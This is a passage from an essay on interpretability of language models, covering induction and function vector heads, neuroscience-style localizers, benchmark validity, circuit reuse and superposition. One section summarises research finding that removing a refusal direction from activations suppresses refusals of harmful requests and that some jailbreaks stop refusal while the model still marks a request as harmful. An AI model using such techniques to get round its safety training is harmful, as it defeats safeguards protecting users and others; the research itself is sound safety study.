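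The coincidence in timing suggested that induction heads cause in-context learning, and Olsson and colleagues tested this by changing the network's design. An induction head normally depends on a head in an earlier layer, so a standard one-layer model cannot have one. When they altered the attention mechanism so that a single layer was enough, one-layer models acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it earlier in training than they had without the change. In small models made only of attention heads, ablating the induction heads removed almost all in-context learning.

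Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for their largest models, so for those models they rated the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning as medium in strength and correlational. Others later repeated the conclusion with fewer qualifications and often applied it to few-shot learning, which Olsson and colleagues had chosen not to measure.

Other researchers studying few-shot tasks found a different mechanism, in which certain heads output a representation of the task itself, such as "give the capital of this country". The sum of these outputs, called a function vector, can make a model do the task without any useful examples. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that these heads attend to the answers in the examples, much as induction heads would. But some of them do not behave like induction heads on repeated random tokens.

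Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two kinds of head in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They scored every head for both roles. For induction, they gave the model 50 random tokens followed by the same 50 again, and measured how much attention the head paid to the token that induction would pick out. For function vectors, they used 10-example prompts and took three steps:

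1. Average the head's output over many prompts for one task, such as "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo, Peru:".
2. Shuffle the answers in the examples, so that they no longer show what the task is.
3. Insert the average output from step 1 while the model processes a shuffled prompt, and see how much its score for the right answer rises.

Yin and Steinhardt treated the top 2% of heads on each score as the induction heads and the function vector heads. In seven of the 12 models the two groups had no heads in common, and in the others they overlapped by 5–15%. But the scores were related, since a typical function vector head ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and vice versa. Ablating one kind could therefore also remove some of the other kind's effect. To prevent this, they also ran ablations that removed high-scoring heads of one kind but spared any in the top 2% for the other.

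They then measured in-context learning both ways, using 19 tasks with 100 prompts each for few-shot accuracy and 10,000 passages of ordinary text for Olsson and colleagues' measure, which they renamed the token-loss difference.

| Heads ablated | Few-shot accuracy | Token-loss difference |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads, sparing function vector heads | Falls about as little as with random heads, in models above 1 billion parameters | Falls more, in models above 345 million parameters |
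| Function vector heads, sparing induction heads | Falls sharply | Falls less |

So someone who measures in-context learning by few-shot accuracy will credit function vector heads, while someone who uses the token-loss difference will credit induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt consider this the main reason their conclusion differs from earlier ones. Model size also matters. The two kinds of head had similar effects on few-shot accuracy in the smallest model, but the function vector heads' lead grew in larger models. On the token-loss difference, the induction heads' lead shrank as models grew.

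The comparison on few-shot accuracy somewhat favours function vector heads, because Yin and Steinhardt selected them by their effect on few-shot tasks but selected induction heads by where they attend in random text. They tested the heads on different tasks from those used for selection, but these were also few-shot tasks. This may exaggerate the importance of function vector heads, but it does not explain why removing induction heads did so little harm in the larger models.

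Induction heads may still matter for how a model acquires few-shot learning. In the models whose training Yin and Steinhardt could follow, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, about when few-shot accuracy began to rise, and function vector heads appeared at around step 16,000. Many function vector heads had started out as induction heads, and no head changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction is a simpler mechanism that helps a model learn the more effective function vector mechanism. If so, the timing that Olsson and colleagues observed was evidence about how models learn few-shot tasks, but a poor guide to which heads do those tasks in the finished model.

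### Brain-imaging localizers in language models

Some researchers have taken both the capability and the test for it from neuroscience. *The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) applied functional localizers, like those used to find the fusiform face area, to language models. It treated each number in the residual stream after each layer as a unit, so a model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per layer has 131,072 units.

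To find "language units", they gave each model 240 sentences and 240 strings of non-words, each 12 items long, and ranked the units by how much more active they were for sentences. They then set the top 1% to zero and asked five models to continue "The quick brown fox". All five produced nonsense, and one mostly repeated the word "fool". When they instead set the same number of randomly chosen units to zero, four models completed the saying correctly and the fifth changed the dog to a lamb.

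Removing even just the top 0.125% of units caused a large drop in performance across ten models and three language benchmarks (Cohen's d of 0.8, compared with 0.1 for random units). The language units also responded more to sentences than to equations or computer code.

These results show that the units matter for processing text, but they don't show that the units serve language rather than thought. People with damage to the brain's language areas can often still reason and do arithmetic. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that they could not look for a similar separation in models, because a model without its language units cannot process a question posed in words.

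They also tried localizers for two other capabilities. Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and other mental states. Its localizer compares ten stories about false beliefs with ten about outdated photographs, maps or signs. For general problem solving, they compared hard arithmetic with easy arithmetic. In the brain, this contrast activates the "multiple demand" network, regions that become more active as almost any task gets harder.

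Here the models differed. In four of ten, ablating the theory of mind units hurt performance more than ablating random units. In three of ten, ablating the problem-solving units had the expected effect, a larger drop on harder mathematics questions. But ranking units always produces a top 1%, even if no unit in the model is related to the capability. With only ten stories on each side, chance differences could easily determine which units rank that high.

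A follow-up that shares two authors with the original study had more discouraging results. Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, used the same two contrasts on 11 language models and five models that also process images, with up to 90 billion parameters. Ablating the top units did not do significantly more harm than both controls (ablating random units and ablating the least active ones) on any of the six benchmarks. On one mathematics benchmark, ablating the least active units did the most harm. On all three theory of mind benchmarks, ablating the units found with the arithmetic contrast did more harm than ablating those found with the false-belief stories.

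Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, suspected the original set of stories was too small. They had GPT-5 write 100 new items for each condition of four localizers, 1,400 in all, and tested 20 models. They also required each selected unit's response to differ significantly between conditions, rather than just taking the highest-ranked units.

Ablating the theory of mind units lowered accuracy on theory of mind tasks by 0.25 on the scale of the statistical model, averaged over language models and localizers. But this was only 0.06 more than the drop from ablating the same number of the least selective units, so most of the harm was not specific to the localized units. The result also depended on the localizer. Ablating units found with stories about false beliefs or economic games lowered accuracy more than ablating the controls, but ablating units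 found with items about irony, deceit and other communication did not. Neuroscientists use all of these materials to find the same network in people.

### What do benchmark scores measure?

Tsvilodub and colleagues also found a reason to doubt that the benchmarks measure the abilities they are named after. Ablating the theory of mind units impaired entity tracking, which is keeping track of which objects are where, about as much as it impaired theory of mind. One of their stories shows why the same ablation might impair both. Tom leaves his keys in a bowl and goes for a run, and Mia moves them to a drawer. To say where Tom will look first, a model has to know where the keys were before and where they are now. It may also have to work out what Tom believes, or it may just pick the first place mentioned.

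A low score can be just as hard to interpret. A model might fail the question about Tom because it lost track of the keys, even if it can attribute beliefs. The scoring method also matters. AlKhamissi and colleagues counted whichever answer a model gave the higher probability, whereas Jamaa and colleagues had the model write an answer, which also tests whether it can follow the instructions. This might partly explain why their results differ.

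Tsvilodub and colleagues list further problems with the available tests. Many theory of mind datasets consist largely of false-belief stories, which test only a small part of how people think about each other's minds. Some datasets have been public for years, so their questions may have been in the models' training data.

Another way to check whether a benchmark's name fits is to see which other scores its scores correlate with, as Eisenberg and colleagues did with tests of self-regulation. Tsvilodub and colleagues compared 48 models on 22 datasets for theory of mind and 16 for pragmatics, the ability to understand what people mean beyond their literal words. Models' average scores on the two sets had a correlation of 0.68, so each accounted for about 46% of the variation in the other.

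That is weak evidence of a shared ability, because the models ranged from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and larger models did better on both sets of tests. Tsvilodub and colleagues therefore tried to predict each model's pragmatics score from its size, whether it had further training after pretraining, and one other score. Theory of mind scores predicted pragmatics scores better than scores on two general language benchmarks did. This suggests that the two sets of tests share something besides basic language ability, though it could be general reasoning, entity tracking or skill at multiple-choice questions.

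They also sorted the theory of mind datasets by seven aspects, such as beliefs, desires and emotions, and found that these labels helped to predict accuracy. That could happen just because some kinds of dataset are easier, since their analysis only tested whether models in general scored higher on some kinds than on others. It would be evidence of separate abilities if some models were better at beliefs and others at emotions, by more than noise would explain.

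So these scores don't settle whether theory of mind and pragmatics are one ability, two or several. Even a thorough study of how scores vary across models would be limited, because language models come in families that share designs and training data. As a result, 48 models provide much less independent evidence than 48 people would. This was less of a problem for Eisenberg and colleagues' study of people.

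### Refusing a request and recognising harm

Sometimes what seems to be one capability turns out to be two. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found a direction in several models' activations that controlled refusal. Removing it suppressed refusals of harmful requests, and adding it made models refuse harmless ones. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) says many people assumed that this direction also represented harmfulness.

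The assumption was natural because the usual method cannot separate harmfulness from refusal. Researchers compare activations on harmful and harmless requests, but a well-trained model refuses most harmful requests and few harmless ones. Any difference in activations could therefore reflect the request's harmfulness, the model's upcoming refusal, or both.

As *Minionese* (2026) explains, Zhao and colleagues took a harmfulness direction from the activations at the user's instruction and a refusal direction from a later token, just before the reply. Steering along the harmfulness direction could make a model classify harmless instructions as harmful, while steering along the refusal direction tended to make it refuse without changing that classification. Zhao and colleagues also found that models sometimes refused requests that their activations marked as harmless. Some jailbreaks, prompts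 designed to get around safety training, stopped a model from refusing even though its activations still marked the request as harmful.

Later evidence mostly supports the split, but the details vary between models. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that steering along a harm direction reversed 33% of one Qwen model's judgements. The same steering at first reversed 23% of a Llama model's judgements, but it reversed none when the researchers repeated the test and added a random direction of equal strength as a control. In a comparison of four models, refusal seemed to depend on harm in two and on broader moral content in a third, while the fourth was unclear. *Risk and Refusal* (2026) still says only that the two processes "appear to be" separable.

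Refusal may also be more than one thing. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal and similar replies, including refusals of dangerous requests, of requests beyond the model's abilities and of questions too vague to answer. It finds distinct directions for them, but steering along any of these directions raised the overall refusal rate in much the same way. The choice of direction mainly affected how the model phrased its refusals. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) likewise finds that refusals for lack of knowledge and refusals for safety share a main direction, with some differences.

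The number of kinds of refusal therefore depends on whether one counts directions or effects on the refusal rate. The distinction between refusal and harm recognition is more secure because, in at least some models, researchers can change one without changing the other. This distinction also matters in practice, since a developer who uses the refusal direction to detect harmful requests will miss some that the model answers and flag some harmless ones that it refuses.

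### Borrowed categories and made-to-order tasks

Psychologists who give someone a false-belief story already have good reason to think that people attribute beliefs to each other, so they only have to show that understanding the story requires that ability. Whether a language model has any such ability is part of the question, so evidence that a test works on people may not apply to the model. The new stories that GPT-5 wrote closely resemble ones that activate the theory of mind network in human brains, but this doesn't show that a model needs theory of mind to answer questions about them.

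Human categories can also divide a task differently than a model does. Researchers trained a model to predict moves in the board game Othello and then used probes to look for a representation of the board. They got very different results depending on whether they described the pieces as black and white or from the point of view of the player whose turn it was. People would normally choose the first description.

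However, researchers can vary a test for a language model more freely than a psychological test for people. A researcher who suspects that a model just picks the first place mentioned can add a sentence in which Mia texts Tom about the drawer, which changes the right answer but not the first place mentioned. The researcher can write thousands of such pairs and run them all on the same model, with no effects of fatigue or of learning from earlier items. Similarly, researchers can shuffle the answers in a few-shot prompt or repeat random tokens that no model could have memorised.

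This advantage is greatest when researchers can state the capability as a rule. In grammatical agreement, for example, "the keys are" and "the keys is" differ by one word, and only the first is correct. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) used the localizer method on such sentence pairs, and the linguists' category held up better than "theory of mind" has. Ablating the top 0.5% of units lowered performance on a grammar benchmark by 5.3% on average, compared with 1.0% for random units. The number of units ablated still mattered, since ablating the top 5% lowered performance by 15.2%, compared with 12.7% for random units.

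Language models' capabilities are therefore better defined than people's where a rule specifies them, as with grammatical agreement or continuing a repeated sequence. Few-shot accuracy and the difference in loss between early and late tokens are also exactly defined, and researchers can avoid most of the confusion about in-context learning by saying which one they mean. For theory of mind and general problem solving, the definitions are no better than in psychology, and the evidence linking the tests to the capabilities is weaker.

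### Should interpretability start from behaviour?

The philosophers Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that researchers looking for beliefs, desires and intentions inside language models start in the wrong place. These researchers usually list the features that define a mental state and then look for an internal representation that has them. For belief, one such list requires the representation to be accurate, fit with others of its kind, occur across many subjects and guide what the model does.

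Friedman and Duede object that other states could meet the same conditions. A lawyer may act on the assumption that a client is innocent without believing it, which philosophers call acceptance. Acceptance can vary with the practical stakes, whereas belief should respond to evidence and not to the stakes. A probe that separates true statements from false ones in a fixed dataset cannot distinguish acceptance from belief, because the stakes don't vary within the dataset.

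They take their model from a 2017 paper in which the neuroscientist John Krakauer and colleagues argued that studying neural circuits without careful study of behaviour had led their field astray. One of its examples concerns weakly electric fish, which sense objects through distortions in their own electric field. Researchers had mapped the fish's responses by applying signals across the whole body. They realised only after observing the fish hunt that such signals mainly come from other fish, while prey produce local ones. They then applied local signals and discovered a filtering mechanism that they had missed in the earlier experiments.

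For language models, Friedman and Duede propose observing behaviour while varying the conversation, including the type of prompt, the available tools and the amount of earlier text in the model's context. They also want severe tests, which a system without the capability would almost certainly fail. In terms of Bayes' rule, this means making P(pass | no capability) very small. The imaging arguments that Poldrack criticised left out a similar term.

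Friedman and Duede give an example from Geng and colleagues, who asked models for their views on questions such as whether to ban single-use plastics, and gave them a related choice, such as which utensils to use. After the models debated the subject or read about it, both their stated views and their choices often shifted. Friedman and Duede point out that one can report this result without deciding whether the models have beliefs. This avoids the problem of naming the capability, but if the result is only about stated views and choices in certain conversations, one can infer little from it about other situations. Friedman and Duede accept that such conclusions will be limited.

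A reply can draw on *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025), which discusses the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary machine that produces intelligent conversation by looking up every response in an enormous table. The machine could converse perfectly, and only someone who looked inside would find that it understood nothing. A similar contrast sometimes appears in real networks during grokking, when a network first memorises its training examples and then, after much more training, abruptly begins to solve new ones. Its internal workings typically become simpler at the same time, as a compact general method replaces the stored examples.

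Friedman and Duede could answer that grokking is visible in behaviour, since the network starts to solve problems that were not in its training data. But that test requires knowing what the training data contained, which outside researchers often don't know for large language models, so evidence about the mechanism can help distinguish memory from a general method. Beckmann and Queloz add that one model may use both at once, along with various shortcuts, in which case its behaviour on a mixed set of questions would average over them.

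Friedman and Duede's complaint about probes is also more about the choice of situations than the method. A researcher could vary the stakes and the evidence, as they recommend, and record a model's activations in each case. They deny only that such internal evidence is the largest part of the answer. The history of in-context learning supports them on one point, because researchers had to distinguish two kinds of behaviour before they could say which attention heads mattered for each. But internal evidence can also improve behavioural tests. Tsvilodub and colleagues' ablations suggest that false-belief stories partly measure entity tracking, so a better test would make the objects easy to track and the characters' beliefs hard to work out.

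## Can a part have one function if many tasks use it?

The visual word form area got its name from studies that compared written words with other images. But it is also active in many tasks that have little to do with print, and Klein gives several examples in *Cognitive Ontology and Region- versus Network-oriented Analyses* (2012). The area is more active when people name a picture of an object than when they read the object's name. It also responds when they name patches of colour, make decisions about the actions that go with an object, or read braille words by touch.

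Researchers usually treat pluripotency as a problem for reverse inference, but Klein thinks it is just as much a problem for forward inference. A contrast between words and checkerboards reveals one of the region's uses, but that is not a good reason to name the region after that use.

### Three responses to a region with many uses

In 2005 the neuroscientists Cathy Price and Karl Friston suggested that brain regions seem to have many functions only because researchers describe those functions too narrowly. Klein illustrates this with the fast Fourier transform, a standard algorithm that breaks a signal into its frequencies. An image program uses it to find fine detail to discard, and an audio program uses it to separate sounds. The broader description "converts a signal from time to frequency, or back" covers both uses as one function.

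Price and Friston therefore look for a function that explains every case in which a region is active. For the word form area, they propose "sensorimotor integration", or combining perception with action. They would drop the narrower label because they think word recognition arises from interactions among several areas.

If they are right, reverse inference becomes certain, because sensorimotor integration occurs whenever the region is active. Klein objects that this conclusion rules out almost nothing. Nearly all of the cortex combines perception with action in some sense, so the base rate of sensorimotor integration is close to 1, and activity in the region can hardly make it more probable. The label also doesn't explain why reading activates this region and not another.

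Klein doubts that further research would always produce a better label, and gives the example of a piston in a diesel truck. Normally the piston compresses fuel and air until they ignite, and passes the power to the crankshaft. When the driver turns on the engine brake, the piston uses power from the wheels to compress air, which slows the truck. Both descriptions are informative, but the one Klein gives to cover both, that the piston speeds the truck up, slows it down or keeps it steady, is true of everything under the hood.

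The piston example is weaker than it looks, because a piston always transfers energy between the gas in the cylinder and the crankshaft. That description covers both cases and isn't true of the radiator. Klein's general description is empty because it gives only the effect on the truck, not what the piston does. An abstract label can therefore be exact, as it is for the Fourier transform, but nobody has found such a label for the word form area.

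Klein would keep the specific labels and tie each one to a context. A reverse inference then takes this form:

1. The function of region R in context C is F.
2. R is active in context C′.
3. C′ falls within C.
4. So the function of R in C′ is F.

For example, if the word form area recognises letter strings whenever people read print, and it is active while someone reads the word "dog", then the area is recognising a letter string. The argument is valid, and its conclusion is specific enough to conflict with some theories of reading.

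However, the first premise assumes that the region does only F in that context, so it is subject to the same uncertainty that Poldrack expressed with a Bayes factor. The third premise requires researchers to know which contexts are alike, and Klein admits that they may be badly wrong about this. Chauhan and colleagues found that even when people saw the same printed strings, the word form area's response depended on what they had to do with them.

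Strictly, Klein means the neural context, the whole network of regions working together. Experimenters use the task as a stand-in for it, but people may do similar tasks with different networks. Braille may be an example. *Repetition Suppression for Mirror Images of Objects and Not Braille Letters* (Korczyk, Rączy and Szwed, 2026) relies on the fact that a brain region usually responds less to something it has just processed. In sighted readers, the word form area responds less to an object that follows its mirror image, but not to a "d" that follows a "b". This shows that the area distinguishes a letter from its mirror image.

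Korczyk and colleagues looked for the same pattern in people blind from birth as they touched braille letters. They found it in the left parietal cortex and the lateral occipital cortex, but not in the word form area. With only 18 people in each experiment, they could have missed a weak effect. But if the result is right, activity in the word form area during braille reading may reflect a different function than it does in sighted readers.

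Michael Anderson, a cognitive scientist, describes each region by its profile across many kinds of task instead of giving it one label. Anderson and Pessoa (2011), in *Quantifying the diversity of neural activations in individual brain regions*, took 1,138 imaging experiments from 11 domains, such as language, vision, emotion and reasoning. They divided the brain into 78 regions and worked out what share of each region's reported activity came from each domain, after correcting for the number of experiments per domain. They then gave each region a diversity score:

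diversity = 1 − s / s_max

Here s is the standard deviation of the 11 shares, and s_max is its value when all the activity comes from one domain. A score of 0 means only one domain activates the region, and a score of 1 means all 11 activate it equally. The average score was 0.70. A typical region, the left inferior temporal cortex, got 34% of its activity from language, 12% each from explicit memory, working memory and reasoning, and smaller amounts from most of the others.

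The left fusiform gyrus, the much larger region around the word form area, scored 0.78. Anderson and Pessoa's figures imply that its most common domain accounted for only about 21% of its activity. If all 11 domains are equally likely beforehand, activity there raises the probability of that domain from 9% to 21%, which is a Bayes factor of about 2.7.

Dividing the brain more finely lowered the average score to 0.52 across 595 small regions, and only two of these were active in a single domain. But the score depends partly on the amount of data. A region active in only five experiments can cover at most five domains, so it cannot score above about 0.65.

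A region's profile shows how far to trust a reverse inference from that region, and it doesn't require one label to cover the region's many uses. However, it lists the tasks that use the region without explaining what the region contributes to them, and it relies on the database's 11 domains. Anderson and Pessoa accept that each region might perform a single operation that many tasks need, as Price and Friston hoped.

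Anderson uses the term neural reuse for the broader idea that the brain does different things by combining the same regions in different ways. *Context-sensitive computational mechanistic explanation in cognitive neuroscience* describes a case in which sighted people wore blindfolds and trained in braille for five days. Afterwards, magnetic stimulation showed that their visual cortex had become causally involved in touch.

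### The same attention heads in two tasks

In a neural network, researchers can check whether a part used in several tasks does the same thing in each. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) did this with GPT-2 medium in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*. One task was indirect object identification, for which Wang and colleagues had described a circuit in GPT-2 small. In the other, "Colored Objects", the prompt gives one solved example and then lists a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter on a table, and the model has to give the colour of the pencil.

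The researchers used path patching to find the most important heads for each task. Of the 32 heads in at least one of the two circuits, 25 (78%) were in both. The shared heads included most of the name movers, which Merullo and colleagues call mover heads because they copy colours as well as names. The heads that detect repetition were also mostly the same. They responded to a repeated name in one task and to the second mention of "pencil" in the other.

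The circuits differed mainly in how other heads direct the mover heads' attention. In the name task, inhibition heads reduce the mover heads' attention to the repeated name. In the colour task, three "content gatherer" heads pass on which object the question is about, and the mover heads then attend to that object's colour. When the researchers stopped the content gatherers from attending to the question, accuracy fell from 49.6% to 35%, about the same as guessing among the three colours. Doing the same to random heads in those layers made no difference.

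Price and Friston's approach works well for the mover heads. The label "raises the logit of whatever token it attends to" covers both tasks. It could easily have been false, as it is for the negative mover head, which lowers the logit of the token it attends to. The label is abstract, but it describes an operation specifically enough to predict the results of experiments.

### Klein's argument applied to an inhibition head

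One of the inhibition heads, head 3 in layer 12, is a harder case. Following Klein's form, someone who knew its function in the name task might argue:

1. When the model has to choose among words mentioned earlier, this head turns the mover heads away from the wrong ones.
2. The head is active in Colored Objects.
3. Colored Objects requires the model to choose among words mentioned earlier.
4. So in Colored Objects, the head turns the mover heads away from the wrong colours.

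The conclusion is false. In the colour task, the head attends to both right and wrong colours, so its output doesn't help the mover heads choose between them. Replacing the inhibition heads' activity increased the model's preference for the right answer by about 1–3%.

The argument is valid, so at least one premise must be false, and here it is the first. That premise wrongly extends evidence from sentences with a repeated name to all choices among earlier words. Limiting the context to those sentences makes the first premise true but the third false, so the argument no longer applies to colours. We can't tell from the wording of the tasks which context is right. For the mover heads, the broad context would have given the right answer.

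Klein could reply that the neural context differs, because content gatherers steer the mover heads in the colour task. That is true, and researchers can check it in a network. But finding out which heads steer the mover heads in a new task requires most of the work needed to find out what the inhibition heads do there, so the argument adds little.

Merullo and colleagues also forced the three inhibition heads and the negative mover head to split their attention equally between the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7% without any new mistakes. Changing only the inhibition heads raised it to 81.5%, and the mover heads then attended less to the wrong colours. The researchers had to specify which colours were wrong, so this doesn't show how the model normally solves the task. But it suggests a better label for the inhibition heads, as heads that turn the mover heads away from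 whatever they themselves attend to. That label covers both tasks and explains why the inhibition heads help in only one of them.

### One operation, different content

More recent work has found other heads whose output changes systematically with the task. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) translated the outputs of attention heads into the words they most resemble. In Llama 3.1 8B, the output of one head in layer 16 translates into words such as "cities" when the prompt asks for the capital of Japan, and "companies" when it asks who makes the Mini E. A general label for this head would be "names the kind of answer the prompt calls for".

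Such a head's activity is poor evidence of which task the model is doing, but the content of its output is good evidence. Researchers who draw reverse inferences in networks should therefore examine the content of a head's output as well as how active the head is. Patterns of brain activity have a similar advantage over the location of activity.

Yang and colleagues found that, for a given task, an average of 73% of the heads of this kind were the same whether the prompt gave instructions or examples. Adding the heads' average outputs from either kind of prompt to prompts that didn't state the task made the model more accurate. Outputs from a related task, such as naming a country's currency, did not have the same effect. However, the definition was lenient, since a head qualified if, in at least 10% of prompts of one style, one of its top ten words described the task.

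Mohapatra and Bassett tested whether the written task or the network's internal state determines what a head responds to. In *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (2026), they gave two models three numbered facts about which links exist between invented names, then asked whether the link in fact 1 was present. They then changed the early activations by adding the average difference between prompts that ask about fact 2 and prompts that ask about fact 1. The text still asked about fact 1, but the models answered as if it asked about fact 2. This change and its reverse worked on all 512 prompts where the two questions had different answers.

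The same heads also began to respond to different facts. In one of the models, Gemma 2 9B, the share of the response that depended on fact 2 rose by 79 percentage points in one head and 97 in another. This supports Klein's view that the relevant context is the state of the network and not the task as the experimenter describes it. But the general label "responds to the fact that the model is checking" also fits. Neither head had much effect on the answer by itself, since restoring its original output reversed less than 2% of the change.

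Not every head has such a tidy description. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) sorts the attention of all 1,024 heads in Mistral 7B by operation, such as attending 9 to 16 tokens back or continuing a repeated pattern. It excludes attention to "sinks", tokens that a head attends to when it has nothing to contribute. For the median head, the most common operation accounted for less than a quarter of the remaining attention. This breakdown by operation resembles one of Anderson's profiles and has a similar limit. The categories describe where a head attends, which might vary widely even for a head that always copies what it attends to.

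McCaffrey (2015) argues in *The Brain's Heterogeneous Functional Landscape* that brain regions are multifunctional in different ways, so neither Price and Friston's approach nor Klein's suits all of them. The same seems true of attention heads. An exact general label works for the mover heads, but a profile may be the best description available so far for many heads in Mistral 7B.

### Does overlap show that two tasks share a procedure?

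Circuits can overlap for reasons other than a shared procedure, so the 78% overlap that Merullo and colleagues found is not conclusive evidence of one. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) compared circuits in five models for six tasks, including addition, true-or-false logic, indirect object identification and school science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the 10% of components with the largest estimated effect. They defined the task's circuit as the components selected in at least half of the examples.

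They then measured how consistent and how specific the circuits were. Consistency was the share of each example's components that belong to the task's circuit. Specificity was how much more accuracy a task loses when researchers ablate its own circuit than when they ablate another task's. They estimated effects with two methods, EAP-IG and RelP.

| Parts | Method | Consistency (median) | Specificity (percentage points) |
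|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and feed-forward blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 |
| Heads and feed-forward blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 |
| Single neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 |
| Single neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 |

With the larger parts, ablating another task's circuit hurt performance on a task almost as much as ablating the task's own circuit. The circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average by the first method, where 1 means identical. Merullo and colleagues' overlap of 0.78, on the same scale, looks less impressive next to that average.

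But much of the overlap that Li and Subramani found came from feed-forward blocks, which Merullo and colleagues did not count. In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components belonged to all six circuits, and 14 of them were feed-forward blocks, which probably do general work that every task needs. Merullo and colleagues also note that in GPT-2 small, the circuit for a number-comparison task shares almost no heads with the one for names. Most importantly, they examined what the shared heads did in each task, which gives better evidence of a shared procedure than any overlap figure does.

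Measured overlap also depends on the method used to find the circuits. Li and Subramani's two methods found circuits for the same task that overlapped by only 0.23, less than the overlap between different tasks under one method. Comparing overlap figures from different studies is therefore risky.

Research on arithmetic also suggests that some reuse is real. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) compares the neurons that matter for sums written in symbols, in computer code and as word problems. The most important neurons tended to be the same in all three formats, while less important ones were more format-specific. If a model needs this shared core, it should fail when it doesn't use it. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) reports that when a model hardly engaged its circuit for numerical sums on a problem written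 in words, it almost always got the answer wrong. When it did engage the circuit, it was more likely to be right but still often failed.

Reuse can also make components look more specialised than they are. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) reports that separate searches for each kind of relation between words selected different sets of heads, but these sets shared a core that also worked for other relations. Someone who ran only one search might have named the core after the relation they were studying, much as researchers named the word form area after words. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) warns against assuming either reuse or its absence in a new setting.

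### Redefining the parts

Price and Friston, Klein, and Anderson all take the parts as given and disagree about how to describe them. Researchers studying neural networks can also divide the network differently, so that each part has fewer uses.

One reason to do this is that many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to unrelated things. The same neuron might be active on recipes in French and on computer error messages. A leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have neurons by giving each feature a direction that involves many neurons. Suppose a network has to store three features, A, B and C, in two neurons:

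| Active feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

A value of −0.5 in neuron 1 could mean B or C, but the two neurons together show which feature is active. To read feature A, a later layer can multiply each neuron's activation by its value in A's row, add the results and treat any negative total as zero. This gives 1 when only A is active and 0 when only B or C is. If A and B are active together, this method gives 0.5 for each. The scheme therefore works best when few features are active at once.

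Features interfere less when there are more neurons. With 4,096 neurons, two random directions typically overlap by about 1/√4,096, or 0.016, compared with 0.5 in the example. A network can therefore store far more than 4,096 features with little interference. Li and Subramani point out that two tasks may then use the same head or feed-forward block without using any of the same features. The overlap between the two tasks' circuits would then not reflect a shared step.

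*Revealing the co-existence of written and spoken language coding neural populations* does something similar for the word form area, testing whether it responds to speech and print with the same neurons. In the study, 22 French speakers saw or heard pairs of words. When both words in a pair were written, or both were spoken, the area responded less if the words were identical than if they were different. The study found no reliable reduction when one word was written and the other spoken. This suggests that the area contains two intermingled groups of neurons, one for print and one for speech. If so, part of the area's pluripotency comes from counting these two groups as one part.

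That conclusion depends partly on not finding a reduction between print and speech. The two written words in an identical pair looked the same, and the two spoken ones sounded the same, which may have made those reductions larger than any reduction between print and speech. However, the same method did detect a reduction between print and speech in another language area. The researchers could only infer the two groups from the average activity of many neurons, whereas researchers can record each neuron in a neural network separately.

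Smaller parts do have fewer uses in networks. Li and Subramani's neuron circuits were much more specific than their circuits of heads and blocks. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, found a similar pattern across 46 tasks in language and in formal, physical and social reasoning. For each task, they identified the 0.1% of neurons with the largest estimated effect. On average across six models, two tasks from the same domain shared 12.9% of these neurons, and two tasks from different domains shared 3.0%. Replacing the activity of one task's neurons lowered accuracy by 25.9% on other tasks in its domain and by 2.5% on tasks in other domains.

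The drawback is that a task no longer has a stable set of parts. In Li and Subramani's study, less than 5% of the neurons that mattered for a typical example belonged to the task's circuit. Ablating the neuron circuit for indirect object identification did not lower accuracy on that task. When Li and Subramani repeated the analysis with sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B, the feature circuits were about as specific as the neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent, even though researchers choose features to represent one thing each.

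This was a preliminary test in one small model, and a different dictionary might have given a different result. The low consistency may also be partly real, because two addition problems with different digits could require different features. In that case, "addition" is too broad a name for what the model does on any one problem.

Redefining the parts as features would not remove the need for context either. Mohapatra and Bassett trained two models to answer whether two links were both present. They took the difference that the first link's presence normally makes to one head's output, and added this vector to that output in different prompts. The answer depended on the first link only when the second was present. When it was, the average squared change the vector caused in a later head was 1.4 times as large in one model and 1.5 times as large in the other. The vector could mean "the first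 link is present" whether or not the second link was there, so even a feature with a single meaning may contribute differently to the output in different contexts.

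## Does removing or altering a part settle what it does?

Researchers can remove or alter any component of a neural network and rerun the same prompt as often as they want, so there is good reason to expect that the objections to reverse inference won't apply to networks. Observing a feature's activity shows only a correlation, but if removing an attention head stops a model from answering "Mary", the head must have played some part in the answer.

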